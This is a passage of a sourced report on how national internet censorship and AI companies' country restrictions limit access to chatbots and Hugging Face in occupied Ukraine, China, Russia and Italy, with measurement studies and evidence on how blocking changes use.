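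Khersontelecom's owner wrote on Facebook that he'd had no choice but to turn on the Crimean circuit. Some residents thanked him, while others accused him of using "enemy internet". A second provider, Brok-X, came back online through Miranda-Media on 2 May, but by the end of 4 May both providers were using Ukrainian carriers again. Ukrainian officials said they had restored the connection through backup channels.

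The reprieve lasted less than four weeks. On 11 May a former head of Miranda-Media returned to run the company, with a new mission to expand into occupied territory, according to CEPA, an American policy institute. At 14:43 UTC on 30 May another outage hit the whole city. Madory, who follows BGP data for the network-monitoring company Kentik, found that within a few days every network in Kherson was either offline or connected through Miranda-Media.

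Routing data can't show whether a provider switched willingly. In a New York Times article that Goldstein Report reprinted as *How Russia Took Over Ukraine's Internet in Occupied Territories*, Maxim Smelyanets, who owns a provider operating in the area, said soldiers went from company to company and "put guns to their head". The Russian authorities then blocked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Ukrainian news sites, and shut off the Ukrainian mobile networks. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of the article describes similar changes in Melitopol and Mariupol. *Russia Is Taking Over Ukraine's Internet* (Burgess, 2022) says crowds reportedly gathered in Kherson to collect blank white SIM cards for a new mobile network that appeared to use Russia's +7 prefix.

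Because the whole city relied on one upstream provider, a single fault could disconnect everyone. Kherson went completely offline for several hours on 26 July 2022, and The Record could not establish why in *Internet disruptions hit Kherson as Ukrainian forces advance* (2022). Andreikovets reported in *The Internet has almost completely disappeared in Kherson* that the networks using Miranda-Media failed again in October, as Ukrainian troops approached.

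### What a rerouted line means for AI access

Ukrainian forces retook Kherson city in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nobody in the city used ChatGPT over the rerouted lines. The consequences for AI use described here apply to the territory that stayed under occupation, and are inferred from how routes, filters and company checks work.

*Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* found that most blocking of AI sites took place in China and Russia. People whose traffic runs through Russia probably lose access to at least some of the AI sites that Russia blocks, but rerouting alone doesn't apply every Russian filter. A Ukrainian provider's own DNS resolver keeps giving correct answers until someone changes it or forges replies in transit. Russia's TSPU inspection devices are mostly installed close to subscribers, so a newly captured provider may not have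 one at first. When Euronews (2022) reported the first Kherson rerouting, the monitoring group NetBlocks said only that the traffic was "likely" subject to Russian internet regulation.

Occupation authorities can also block services that Russia allows. In July 2022, the leaders of the Luhansk and Donetsk republics announced bans on Google's search engine a day apart, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians banned Google in occupied Donbas*. The search engine remained available in Russia. Chatbots that work in Moscow therefore may not work in Donetsk.

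A request that gets past the filters still has to pass the AI company's location check. Rerouting alone doesn't change a subscriber's IP address, so a company that relies on registration records may still place that person in Ukraine, while one that estimates location from routes or delays may place them in Russia. People who switch to a Russian mobile operator get one of its addresses and will probably appear to be in Russia by either method.

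Ukrainian address records are unreliable because providers have sold or leased out many addresses during the war. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Ukrtelecom was routing only 29% of the IPv4 ranges it had controlled at the start of the war, and that much of its former address space had gone to more than 100 providers around the world, including Amazon and AT&T.

A Russian SIM card is another obstacle because Anthropic checks users' phone numbers, according to its *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. Russia isn't on Anthropic's list of supported locations, so a resident with only a Russian number would fail the check even if the company counted their town as part of Ukraine.

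### Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk in company lists

American sanctions give companies a separate reason to refuse people in some of these regions, however their traffic is routed. OpenAI at first excluded all of Ukraine. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the country's deputy minister of digital transformation, said this was because the company had to block Crimea and the two separatist republics but didn't know how to tell their users from other Ukrainians, according to Sundries' *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Ukraine in order not to violate the sanctions*.

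OpenAI now lists Ukraine but doesn't identify the exceptions it makes there. Bornyakov's account suggests they are Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk. It is unclear whether OpenAI also excludes the occupied parts of the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions.

Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list for its developer tools, AI Studio and the Gemini API, both include Ukraine without mentioning Crimea, Donetsk or Luhansk. Neither includes Russia. The companies may still exclude users in the occupied regions, since a company can set out its sanctions rules elsewhere. In *Sanctions compliance*, Google excludes Crimea and the Donetsk and Luhansk republics from its publisher products, which websites use to earn money from advertising. That page doesn't name Kherson or Zaporizhzhia, and it doesn't cover Gemini.

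Google's app store shows how much discretion a company has in applying sanctions. In January 2015 Google told a developer in Crimea that it was cutting the peninsula off from free apps as well as paid ones, according to Kyiv Post's *Google closes Google Play for Crimeans due to sanctions*. Under Google's later guidance, users in Crimea and the two republics can download free apps from Google Play but can't buy anything. A chatbot company could in principle make a similar distinction between free and paid accounts, though none of the three country lists mentions one.

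The German translation company DeepL is much more explicit. Its *Restricted Territories* (2025) covers Crimea, the Donetsk and Luhansk republics, Zaporizhzhia, Kherson and "any other occupied regions of Ukraine". Residents can at least tell from this that DeepL may refuse them, but DeepL still has to work out who is in an occupied region as the front line moves.

### What nobody has measured

The evidence for the changed routes is strong. Kentik and Cloudflare each saw the switch in Kherson in their own data, and Cloudflare also saw where users' requests arrived. Press reports and residents' accounts document the blocking of social networks and news sites, but in less technical detail. No published study appears to have tested whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini works on a connection in occupied Ukraine.

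Existing measurements can't fill this gap. The DNS study of AI sites located its resolvers only by country, so it can't distinguish Donetsk from Kyiv or show whether a company would accept the user. *Tracking Internet Disruptions in Ukraine* (Holzbauer, Strobl and Ullrich, 2025) draws on three years of scans of the country's IP addresses. The published data cover how many addresses respond, how long replies take and which network announces each block of addresses, so they can show an outage or a new route but not a refused chatbot request.

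Someone inside the territory would have to try each service without a VPN to get the local result, then with one for comparison. Residents already use VPNs to reach Ukrainian media, but RSF's *In Russian-occupied Ukrainian territories, staying informed has become a clandestine act* cites a resident who said access to one platform stayed unstable even with a VPN. *Ukraine's Information Vacuum* reports that people also face arrest if officials find a VPN or other signs that they have viewed banned content.

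## 2022–2024: foreign chatbots meet national filters and company country lists

From ChatGPT's early weeks, OpenAI did not accept users from China, Russia or Iran. China's national filter began blocking ChatGPT in March 2023, about three months after its release, so people there had to get around both the filter and OpenAI's restrictions. Russia's filter still allowed ChatGPT in spring 2024, when researchers first tested AI sites on a large scale, but Russians still couldn't officially use it.

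### ChatGPT in China before the block

*OpenAI's latest chatbot is sending Chinese users into a frenzy* (Jiang, December 2022) reported that registering for ChatGPT required a foreign phone number. People without one could turn to WeChat, where developers had opened dozens of public accounts that passed messages to OpenAI's developer interface. As with any relay service, the user's phone never contacted OpenAI, so the filter could interfere only with the connection between the operator's server and OpenAI, and only if that server was in China.

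The first restrictions therefore applied to the accounts. WeChat's owner, Tencent, shut several ChatGPT programs in December 2022, according to an early version of a Reuters story. In February 2023, Feng, in *ChatGPT ban*, found four more services disabled or suspended, one for "violating relevant laws and regulations". Two of the operators had told users to move to new accounts, which still worked when Feng checked. Another operator said regulators had asked it not to talk to the media.

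On 22 February, Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, even through third parties. According to The Business Post's *Don't offer ChatGPT services* (2023), which relayed the report, tech companies also had to notify regulators before launching similar services of their own. Reuters reported that month, in *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options*, that the Chinese authorities had not blocked ChatGPT, while OpenAI refused sign-ups from mainland China, Hong Kong, Iran, Russia and parts of Africa.

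OpenAI told Reuters that it wanted to offer its technology everywhere but that conditions in certain places prevented this. As of mid-2026, OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* lists all 54 African states, including those missing earlier, but still omits mainland China, Hong Kong, Iran and Russia. The African gaps seem to have come from a slow rollout and the others from a settled policy. Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026) counted at least 40 countries and territories missing from OpenAI's list. Surfshark sells VPNs, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check its count against the list.

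### When China blocked AI sites

The best evidence on dates comes from GFWeb, a system that tests millions of websites from inside and outside China. Its data, to which the news site Rest of World had early access (Chiu, 2024), show that China blocked ChatGPT's domain on 2 March 2023. This fits the Reuters report that the domain was still open in February. In March the filter also blocked dozens of other chatbots and sites that used ChatGPT's technology. Some of these were probably attempts to get around OpenAI's restrictions, since Chinese developers had been building mirror sites for that purpose.

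Apart from sites that appeared to use ChatGPT's technology, most of the blocked AI sites were tools for editing video and images. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Chiu that the party fears content-generation platforms it doesn't control. He thought the blocks made it harder for an average person to produce, say, a video mocking party leaders, but he did not expect them to stop developers with VPNs.

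Chiu also found that blocking rose around the time new AI rules appeared, in January and August 2023, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the rules caused the rise. In spring 2024 the filter blocked hundreds of religious AI sites, including Biblechat.ai, but developers were launching many more such sites at the time, so there were more to block. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, thinks censors are applying their old procedure to a new kind of site, blocking the names with the heaviest traffic first and discovering others over time. He takes blocking in batches as a sign that officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have made a decision.

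### Testing 61 AI sites through DNS

GFWeb is useful for dating blocks in one country, while *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, by Harel Berger and Yuval Shavitt, compares countries. Between 1 March and 29 April 2024, they looked up 61 domains for chatbots, image generators, writing assistants and other AI tools through more than 850,000 DNS resolvers, covering almost every country. They sent nearly all the queries from data centres in Europe and North America. They queried important resolvers such as Google's every 20 minutes and small local ones about twice a week.

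The researchers checked whether the address in each DNS answer belonged to the right autonomous system. They did not require an exact address, because large services move traffic between their own machines. In China, however, the filter's forged answers often contain Facebook addresses, so a forged answer for Llama, the open-weight model family from Facebook's owner, Meta, could count as correct.

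China blocked 14 of the 61 domains, according to Berger and Shavitt. For nine of them, 97% or 98% of the answers from 124,728 Chinese resolvers were false. The evidence for the other five is less direct, because 78% to 84% of those lookups failed, mostly by timing out, and only 12% to 21% returned a false address. They traced the timeouts to their query system's settings and concluded that China most likely blocked these five too.

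| Kind of site | Nearly all answers false | Mostly timeouts, probably blocked | Examples with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | ChatGPT, Character.AI | Llama | Claude, Bard |
| Sites for trying several models | Poe, LMSYS Chat | | Vercel |
| Image generators | Civitai, StarryAI | DreamStudio, OpenArt | Midjourney |
| Homework and writing help | Course Hero | | Grammarly, QuillBot |
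| Tools for several media | DeepAI | Writesonic | Runway |
| Storytelling | | NovelAI | |
| Model library | Hugging Face | | |

GFWatch, an earlier system for measuring China's DNS filter, supports four of the five uncertain cases. It had recorded all of the 14 domains except Llama's as censored. It also listed openai.com and Vercel, for which Berger and Shavitt got correct answers. The GFWatch entries are undated, so China may have lifted those two blocks, or the two methods may disagree.

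In the last week of March, only 2,708 of the 256,234 answers from Chinese resolvers for ChatGPT were correct, about 1%. For Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini, only 4 of 258,072 were wrong. The queries came from abroad, so the filter at China's border could forge the answers itself. Much of the study's data probably came from that one filter, rather than from more than 100,000 resolvers each censoring ChatGPT.

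Hong Kong and Macao are outside that filter. Only 0.2% of resolvers in Hong Kong and 0.3% in Macao blocked ChatGPT, though the big network hubs in mainland Guangdong are only a few milliseconds away. People in both territories still couldn't officially use it because OpenAI excluded them too, so they encountered almost the same failure as mainland users, but for a different reason.

OONI's volunteers found that China blocked Bard at the connection stage, after a correct DNS answer. Censored Planet's data also showed interference with web requests to Bard and openai.com. These findings contradict Berger and Shavitt on Bard. They describe China's choices as inconsistent because it blocked ChatGPT but not Claude or Bard, but a correct DNS answer rules out only DNS blocking. Neither OONI nor Censored Planet had comparable data on Claude at the time, so it was unclear whether Claude was open or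 blocked by another method.

The study has other limits. A DNS lookup covers a whole domain, so Berger and Shavitt could not test OpenAI's image and video generators separately from openai.com. Resolvers might also treat queries from cloud companies differently from queries by ordinary subscribers. Some resolvers may belong to customers renting a server rather than to the internet provider, but the pattern held across so many resolvers that a few such cases would hardly affect the result.

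### Partial blocking in Russia

In Russia, Berger and Shavitt queried more than 59,000 resolvers during the last two weeks of April and found no nationwide block of any of the 61 domains. Some networks blocked Llama's site or Course Hero, which offers AI homework help, but the big providers Rostelecom, Beeline and MegaFon returned correct addresses for both. The nine networks in the study's table of Russian blocking accounted for only 214 of the tested resolvers.

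Results varied even within a single provider. At TransTeleCom, 40% of 140 resolvers blocked Llama, 41.5% returned the right address, and the rest alternated between the two. For Course Hero, 73% returned the right address. On RUNNet, the university network, all ten resolvers blocked Course Hero, but only two consistently blocked Llama. Providers also differed in how they blocked sites, and some used several methods.

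A block aimed at Facebook probably also blocked Llama. Russia had banned Facebook in March 2022, and Llama's DNS name was an alias for a machine under facebook.com. TransTeleCom's resolvers replaced that Facebook name with one of their own, which led to a block page. A developer could therefore lose access to an AI model because of a dispute over a social network. The study doesn't establish why some networks blocked Course Hero.

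DNS tests probably understate blocking in Russia, since the state's TSPU boxes usually block sites by reading the site name in the connection. But OONI, whose tests from inside the country also cover this method, found no block on ChatGPT or Bard in the same weeks. The larger obstacle for Russians was OpenAI's own list of supported countries, which left out Russia. Berger and Shavitt found no large-scale blocking of AI sites outside China and Russia, but they gave no separate figures for Iran, where OpenAI also refused users.

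### The later OONI record

OONI's data from China have been thin since July 2023, when the authorities blocked its website and apparently stopped its test program from submitting results. OONI found forged DNS answers and forged connection resets for its site. Russia blocked OONI's public database, OONI Explorer, on 11 September 2024. According to *Report on Russia blocking OONI Explorer* (Xynou, 2024), the regulator had objected only to a Russian translation of data about circumvention tools, but the block covered the whole site. It prevents Russians from reading results there, which is separate from running the tests.

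The *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) by Voidly, a censorship tracker that also makes a VPN, compiled OONI results for five AI domains from 12 to 25 April 2026. In China, tests of ChatGPT and Gemini failed throughout, while Claude's site loaded normally. The ChatGPT and Claude results match the DNS results from two years earlier. Gemini, then called Bard, had passed the DNS test, but OONI's test also covers later stages of the connection, where it had already found Bard blocked in 2024.

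The sample is small, and its exact size is unclear. Voidly reports 14 probes of ChatGPT in Russia with an anomaly rate of 6.2%, but one failure in 14 single tests would be about 7%. The period lasted 14 days, so each "probe" may be a daily summary of several tests. Voidly interprets Russia's rates of 3.8% to 8.1% across all five domains as a sign of filtering by providers, but they could just as well be ordinary faults, because the same table shows "interference" in Canada, Germany and the United States.

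Voidly also tells developers that software built on Anthropic's API will behave differently in China from software built on OpenAI's. That goes beyond its evidence, which covers only whether Claude's website responds. Anthropic doesn't serve China, as Voidly acknowledges in a later article, so it refuses users there even when they can connect.

### OpenAI closes the developer interface

OpenAI's country list had always applied to its developer interface, but for the first year and a half many developers in unsupported countries used the interface anyway. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* calls this a backdoor around the block on the app. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers to say it would block this traffic from 9 July. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) names China, North Korea, Iran and Russia among the countries affected.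 The restrictions also affected Hong Kong and Macao.

OpenAI did not say why it was acting then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China's Access to Its AI Tools* (2024) quoted a spokeswoman who said only that the company was taking "additional steps" against traffic from unsupported regions. At the time, the US government was pressing to limit Chinese access to advanced AI, and a month earlier OpenAI had said it cut off at least five covert influence operations. Either could have influenced the decision, but neither shows that a government ordered it. ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool* reports that OpenAI had also not explained why it excluded particular territories.

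The warnings also reached developers with no office in China. In the forum thread *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, a developer was baffled by OpenAI's email because their company's app ran on Cloudflare, which runs code on machines in hundreds of locations. Another forum member suggested that a user in an unsupported place would reach the nearest Cloudflare machine, which would then call OpenAI from there. Support staff eventually explained that about 5% of the traffic had come from China, Hong Kong and Macao. To keep the account, the developer began admitting only users from supported countries, which meant OpenAI had in effect made its customers enforce the country list on their own users.

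In the same months, Chinese regulators were punishing relay services. Feng reported in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that one studio in Chongqing ran more than ten websites and offered ChatGPT on some of them "without going through a safety assessment". The local branch of the Cyberspace Administration summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable access. A border filter would have worked poorly here because visitors were opening a Chinese website. An address check at OpenAI also works poorly if the relay rents a server in a supported country such as Singapore, but a regulator can find the operator wherever the server is.

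### Telling a network block from a company geoblock

Suppose someone in Shenzhen can't open ChatGPT. The DNS lookup returns an address that belongs to Facebook, so the request fails on the network before it reaches OpenAI. If the user connects through a VPN server in Hong Kong, the request reaches OpenAI, which displays a message that it doesn't support the location. With a VPN server in Japan the page loads, but registration may then fail because the user has a Chinese phone number. Because the network block comes before the company's checks, someone who stops testing at the first failure will blame the Chinese government alone, even though OpenAI would have refused access anyway.

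Testers can separate the causes by changing one part of the connection at a time:

| Result | More likely cause | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup returns an unrelated organization's address | Network block | Send the same lookup to a Chinese address that runs no DNS service |
| The connection resets when it carries the service's name | Network block | Send the name to an unrelated server, and another name to the service |
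| A refusal arrives over an encrypted connection with a valid certificate | Company geoblock | Repeat from an address in a supported country |
| The page loads, but one account works and another doesn't | Company check on phone, payment or ownership | Use both accounts on the same connection |
| The connection times out | Unclear | Repeat on other networks and at other times |

Web servers have a dedicated code, 451, for pages withheld for legal reasons. *ICLab* (2019), a study that measured censorship partly through VPN servers in many countries, found 23 websites that returned it. Six other addresses returned the older code 403 with a notice that the visitor's location was not allowed. OpenAI also uses 403. It isn't always clear from the code who wanted the page blocked. For example, two pornographic sites returned 451 to visitors in Russia through Cloudflare, with no explanation. The study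 also lists under geoblocking a case in which netflix.com resolved to a reserved address from a VPN server in the United States, a result that looks just like DNS censorship by a state.

*Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) warns that a censor can also inject a fake refusal page. A valid certificate makes that unlikely, but it doesn't rule out two other possibilities the study raises: the user's country may let a request out but block the response, or the government where the server is located may pressure the company into refusing. The study therefore concludes that nobody can perfectly separate a server's own choice from censorship.

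I would put more weight on the second problem for AI.

*A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) makes the same point with a company's server that turns away Chinese visitors because the company's own government has ordered sanctions. Network tests can locate a block, but finding out who ordered it takes laws, letters or statements from the people involved. OpenAI has not given its reasons for the July closure, so it remains unclear who ordered it.

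A company can also refuse a connection because it gets the location wrong. In June 2025 a developer writing as Ashuro on Google's cloud forum reported that OpenAI was rejecting servers in Seoul, although OpenAI supports South Korea.

It is easy to misclassify cases when counting blocks by states and blocks by companies. In June 2026, Voidly's *AI is blocked two ways* tried to assign a cause to each service that was unavailable in each country. It first attributed four cases to states and most of the rest to companies. A correction on 24 June put the split at about 20 each, because the first version had left out 16 countries where Voidly thought the state was blocking Hugging Face. Neither count is usable. Voidly has since placed the figures under review because they relied partly on Censored Planet data and records of internet outages that it no longer accepts as evidence of blocking.

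### Hugging Face and the supply of open-weight models

Hugging Face is a New York company that runs a public website where AI developers share open-weight models, datasets for training and testing, and demonstrations that run in a browser. The site held more than 365,000 models in October 2023, according to *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China* (Matsakis, 2023).

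According to GFWeb, China first blocked Hugging Face on 7 May 2023. L-Squared recounts in *Hugging Face Blocked! "Self-Castrating" China's ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that a user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu complained about the block the next day, but access soon returned. The lasting block began by 12 September. Hugging Face confirmed the problem in October and told Matsakis that "there's not much we can do against government regulations for now". By spring 2024, 98% of the DNS answers that Berger and Shavitt collected for the site in China were false.

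None of these accounts reports a reason from a Chinese authority. L-Squared and Matsakis both point to the rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, since Hugging Face offers many models that nobody has registered with the regulator. That could explain the September block, but the rules were not yet in force in May. In *China may stay permanently behind the US in generative AI*, Xu blames the datasets, noting that China tolerates GitHub, a similar site that mostly holds code, and that one of Hugging Face's most downloaded datasets includes questions on history and politics. This is a reasonable guess, though Xu states it as a fact. China has also blocked GitHub for short periods. L-Squared attributes the lack of a permanent ban to GitHub's importance to Chinese programmers, whose complaints included a public one from the executive Kai-Fu Lee in 2013.

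Blocking this site has a different effect from blocking a chatbot, because people can keep using models they have already downloaded and give copies to colleagues. The block cuts off new models, corrected versions and data, and separates developers from the place where others publish and discuss their work. The demonstrations need a live connection and run on another domain, hf.space. A forum thread, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, suggests that this domain has stopped working there too, but it cites user reports and no formal measurement.

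Chinese substitutes for Hugging Face were much smaller in 2023. Alibaba's ModelScope had just over 1,000 models at the end of July. A search for "Llama" on Gitee, a Chinese counterpart to GitHub, turned up about 200 results, compared with more than 9,000 on Hugging Face. Chinese companies were reluctant to put their models on a competitor's site, according to L-Squared, and Baidu's version required developers to use Baidu's own programming framework. An engineer in Beijing who went by Johnson7788 wrote that the block had made training models almost impossible. He spent nearly a month phoning and emailing government offices, trying to get Hugging Face restored. A government chatbot replied that his question was too profound, and the offices passed him from one to another.

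Most people never download a model's parameters, so the block took away nothing they used directly. Among developers, it mattered most to those with the fewest resources. Businesses and universities often have legal VPN access, while students and independent programmers may have only an unreliable VPN or be afraid to use one. L-Squared mentions that the authorities had recently confiscated three years' salary from a programmer for using a VPN.

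A VPN would not solve the problem for companies that make chatbots for the public, either. Draft security requirements from 2023 barred them from training on information that China blocks and from building on foundation models not registered with the regulator. Under those terms, a block on Hugging Face would also bar these companies from training on its datasets, even if they could still download them.

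## How far blocking changed what people used, 2014–2024

Students and independent programmers who lost access to Hugging Face could still reach it if they had a working VPN and dared to use it. Almost every block can be bypassed, so its effect depends on how many people make the effort to do so.

Researchers have disagreed about how far blocking changes what people use. When Roberts (2014) studied censorship in China in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, many scholars thought it would fail in the internet age because anyone determined enough could find the forbidden material. On this view, a block mostly teaches people to use evasion tools, which then open every other blocked site. The opposing view is that friction is enough to make most people switch to something easier. Friction here means a little extra time, expense or effort, such as having to start a VPN before each visit.

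Studies of ordinary websites have found that blocking sometimes reduces use even among people who know how to get around it, and sometimes leaves use steady while evasion tools spread. The first pattern is expected if friction matters most, and the second if evasion does.

### Free access for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied what students did when given a way around blocking. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already used evasion tools. They gave about two thirds of the others, chosen at random, a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool that normally cost $25 a month. Their main results cover the 1,372 students who completed the final survey in April 2017.

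Only 55% of the students who received access to the evasion tool and no further encouragement activated it. They had probably seen the offer, because 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service, which was announced through the same channels, activated it within a week. Of the students who actively used the evasion tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

Active users in this group did use it for other things, spending an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites. They spent the most time on Google's services, followed by YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. This result is more relevant to AI, because a chatbot that helps with coursework is more like Google than like a foreign newspaper.

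Some students also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. Newsletters describing the blocked outlets had no visible effect. Quizzes that paid $2.50 for an answer found on the front page of the Chinese-language New York Times raised reading of that site to 5.6 minutes a week among students who had activated the tool. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the encouraged students with access paid to renew it when the free subscription ended. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how much they would value foreign news. A filter can therefore suppress demand by keeping people from trying a service, though this should work less well against a product as famous as ChatGPT.

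### Instagram in China, 2014

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, days after protests began in Hong Kong. Chen and Yang cite this as an example of a sudden block increasing demand for evasion tools. The evidence includes 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that users tagged with a location in mainland China. An average of 6,368 people in this sample posted each day before the block. Afterwards the average fell to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier figure, and all of these people must have been bypassing the block.

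Many people seem to have learned how to get around the block that same day. An app called VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. The rate of Twitter sign-ups in China jumped by more than 600%, although Twitter had been blocked since 2009, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose. This is called a gateway effect, in which people who get a tool to keep up one habit also gain access to everything else that is blocked. At first, most of the new Twitter users followed entertainers and athletes.

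Still, the block removed almost half of Instagram's daily posters in the sample, and those who stayed had been getting more likes and comments than those who left. The sample also includes only people who tag their location, a small and perhaps unusual minority of users. Twitter is an example of a block's effect over several years. A rough calculation from tagged posts suggests that, before the Instagram block, Hong Kong had about 65 times as many daily Twitter posters per internet user as mainland China.

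A gateway effect is most likely when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and people are unlikely to be punished for evading the block. China slowed Google for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have gradually led people to stop using it without giving them a sudden reason to get a VPN. A crisis can also give people that reason. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that evasion rose when people urgently wanted news about the pandemic.

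### VKontakte in Ukraine, 2017

Ukraine's May 2017 block on VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network similar to Facebook, is the clearest case of a block that made a service harder to reach but not inaccessible, because Ukrainians could still legally use it through a VPN. In *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, Golovchenko compared users living within 50 kilometres of Crimea on the Ukrainian side, where the ban applied, with users in Crimea, where it did not. Before the ban, posting had followed similar trends in both groups.

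At least 90% of users in the blocked area were still logging in a month or more after the ban, according to Golovchenko's summary on The Journal of Politics blog (2021), but they posted much less than before. Whether the ban appears to have worked therefore depends on whether one counts logins or posts. Pro-Russian users reduced their posting as much as pro-Ukrainian ones, so Golovchenko attributes the drop to inconvenience rather than political loyalty.

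The comparison probably understates the ban's effect. Until July 2017, the ban also reached people in Crimea whose traffic still went through Ukraine, and any drop in their posting would shrink the difference between the two sides.

Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019) reports that users in a separate sample made 101,000 posts a day before the ban and an average of 38,000 after it, a drop of about 62%. From April 2018 the number fell by another 10,000, perhaps because the remaining users had lost their audience. *The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine* (2019) found that those who stayed were on average more connected than before and followed more groups, so the ban may have left a smaller but more committed community.

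Many Ukrainians could use Facebook instead. Newsweek reported that its membership in Ukraine reached nine million, a fifth of the population, after the ban. A drop like the second one on VK is less likely with a chatbot, because it answers just as well when nobody else in the country can use it, while a social network gets worse as friends leave.

### ChatGPT's four weeks away from Italy

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Under this pressure, OpenAI geoblocked the service in Italy from 31 March to 28 April.

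Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the withdrawal to study programmers. They took public activity by more than 36,000 users of GitHub, the code-sharing site, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the withdrawal with the same days of the week after, and measured the effect as a difference between two changes:

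effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. The main outcome was whether a user produced any code-related output on a given day, which users did on about 23% of days. The withdrawal had no significant overall effect on this outcome.

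The results differed by experience, which Kreitmeir and Raschky judged by account age. Users who had joined in 2017 or later became more active. Their chance of producing something rose by 1.9 percentage points, or about 8%, over the four days, and by about 10% in the first two. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and tasks attached to a project, but otherwise changed little. Among people working on the same projects, though, experienced Italians also produced slightly less than their foreign colleagues.

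The evidence for some of these effects is weak. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested many outcomes, so a few were likely to show effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the probability of seeing such a rise in newer users' output by chance was between 9% and 18%, depending on how they defined output. The evidence for the result on accepted changes was much stronger after the correction.

They suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been wasting beginners' time, or that it was simply a distraction. Later evidence fits the first explanation. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research in which less experienced programmers used AI in more of their code, but only experienced ones became more productive. The same research estimated that the AI-assisted share of code in the United States rose from about 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% at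 the end of 2024. A withdrawal in early 2023 therefore removed a tool that most programmers had barely begun to rely on, and one today would probably disrupt their work far more.

This study has only indirect evidence of how many Italians kept using ChatGPT. Searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's relative scale on the first working day than an estimate of what they would have been without the block, and about 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of a version of the anonymity network Tor that is harder to block rose by about 9%. The search spike faded within days, which could mean that people had found a tool that worked or that they had given up.

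GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, so some programmers had a legal substitute at work. Others could evade the restriction only at home, because many employers forbid VPNs on work machines. Using a substitute or evading the restriction would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of losing AI help altogether.

### More ChatGPT in papers from countries without it

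Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific writing. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to distinguish the originals from the polished versions. In tests, the classifier was right about 97% of the time on biology and medicine abstracts and 94% on abstracts from arXiv, which mostly hosts computing, physics and mathematics papers.

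They then ran it on preprints, papers posted before journal review. In August 2023 it flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where OpenAI allowed ChatGPT. Over the whole period to March 2024, they found a gap of 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points on arXiv, after adjusting for month and field. They counted a paper as coming from a restricted country only if all its authors worked in one.

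In the first two months, when ChatGPT had no major public rival, the main analysis found no significant gap in use between countries with and without access. Two checks in the appendix, which assigned each paper to the country of its first or last author, found significantly less use on arXiv from restricted countries, by 2.5 and 2.9 percentage points. Classifier error, rather than the restrictions, could account for much of this gap. Before ChatGPT existed, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.5% of arXiv abstracts from countries with access and 2.8% from those without, a difference of 1.7 points. Many papers posted in those two months were also probably written before ChatGPT came out, so there was little use to detect anywhere.

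The later gap is too large for such errors to explain, though it has other possible causes:

- **Greater need.** Researchers who do not write in English every day have more to gain from a tool that polishes English. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher where ChatGPT was restricted. That narrows the difference in need without removing it, because pressure to publish in English also varies between those countries.
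- **Different uses.** Scientists with legal access may have used ChatGPT for code or literature searches and written their own abstracts. The classifier would miss all of that.
- **Other models.** Some authors may have used another chatbot. Baidu's Ernie Bot opened to the Chinese public only on 31 August 2023, after the gap had appeared, but it could have contributed to the later figures.
- **Prompts.** The training examples came from six ways of asking ChatGPT to rewrite an abstract. If Chinese authors happened to phrase their requests more like those six, the classifier would catch them more often.

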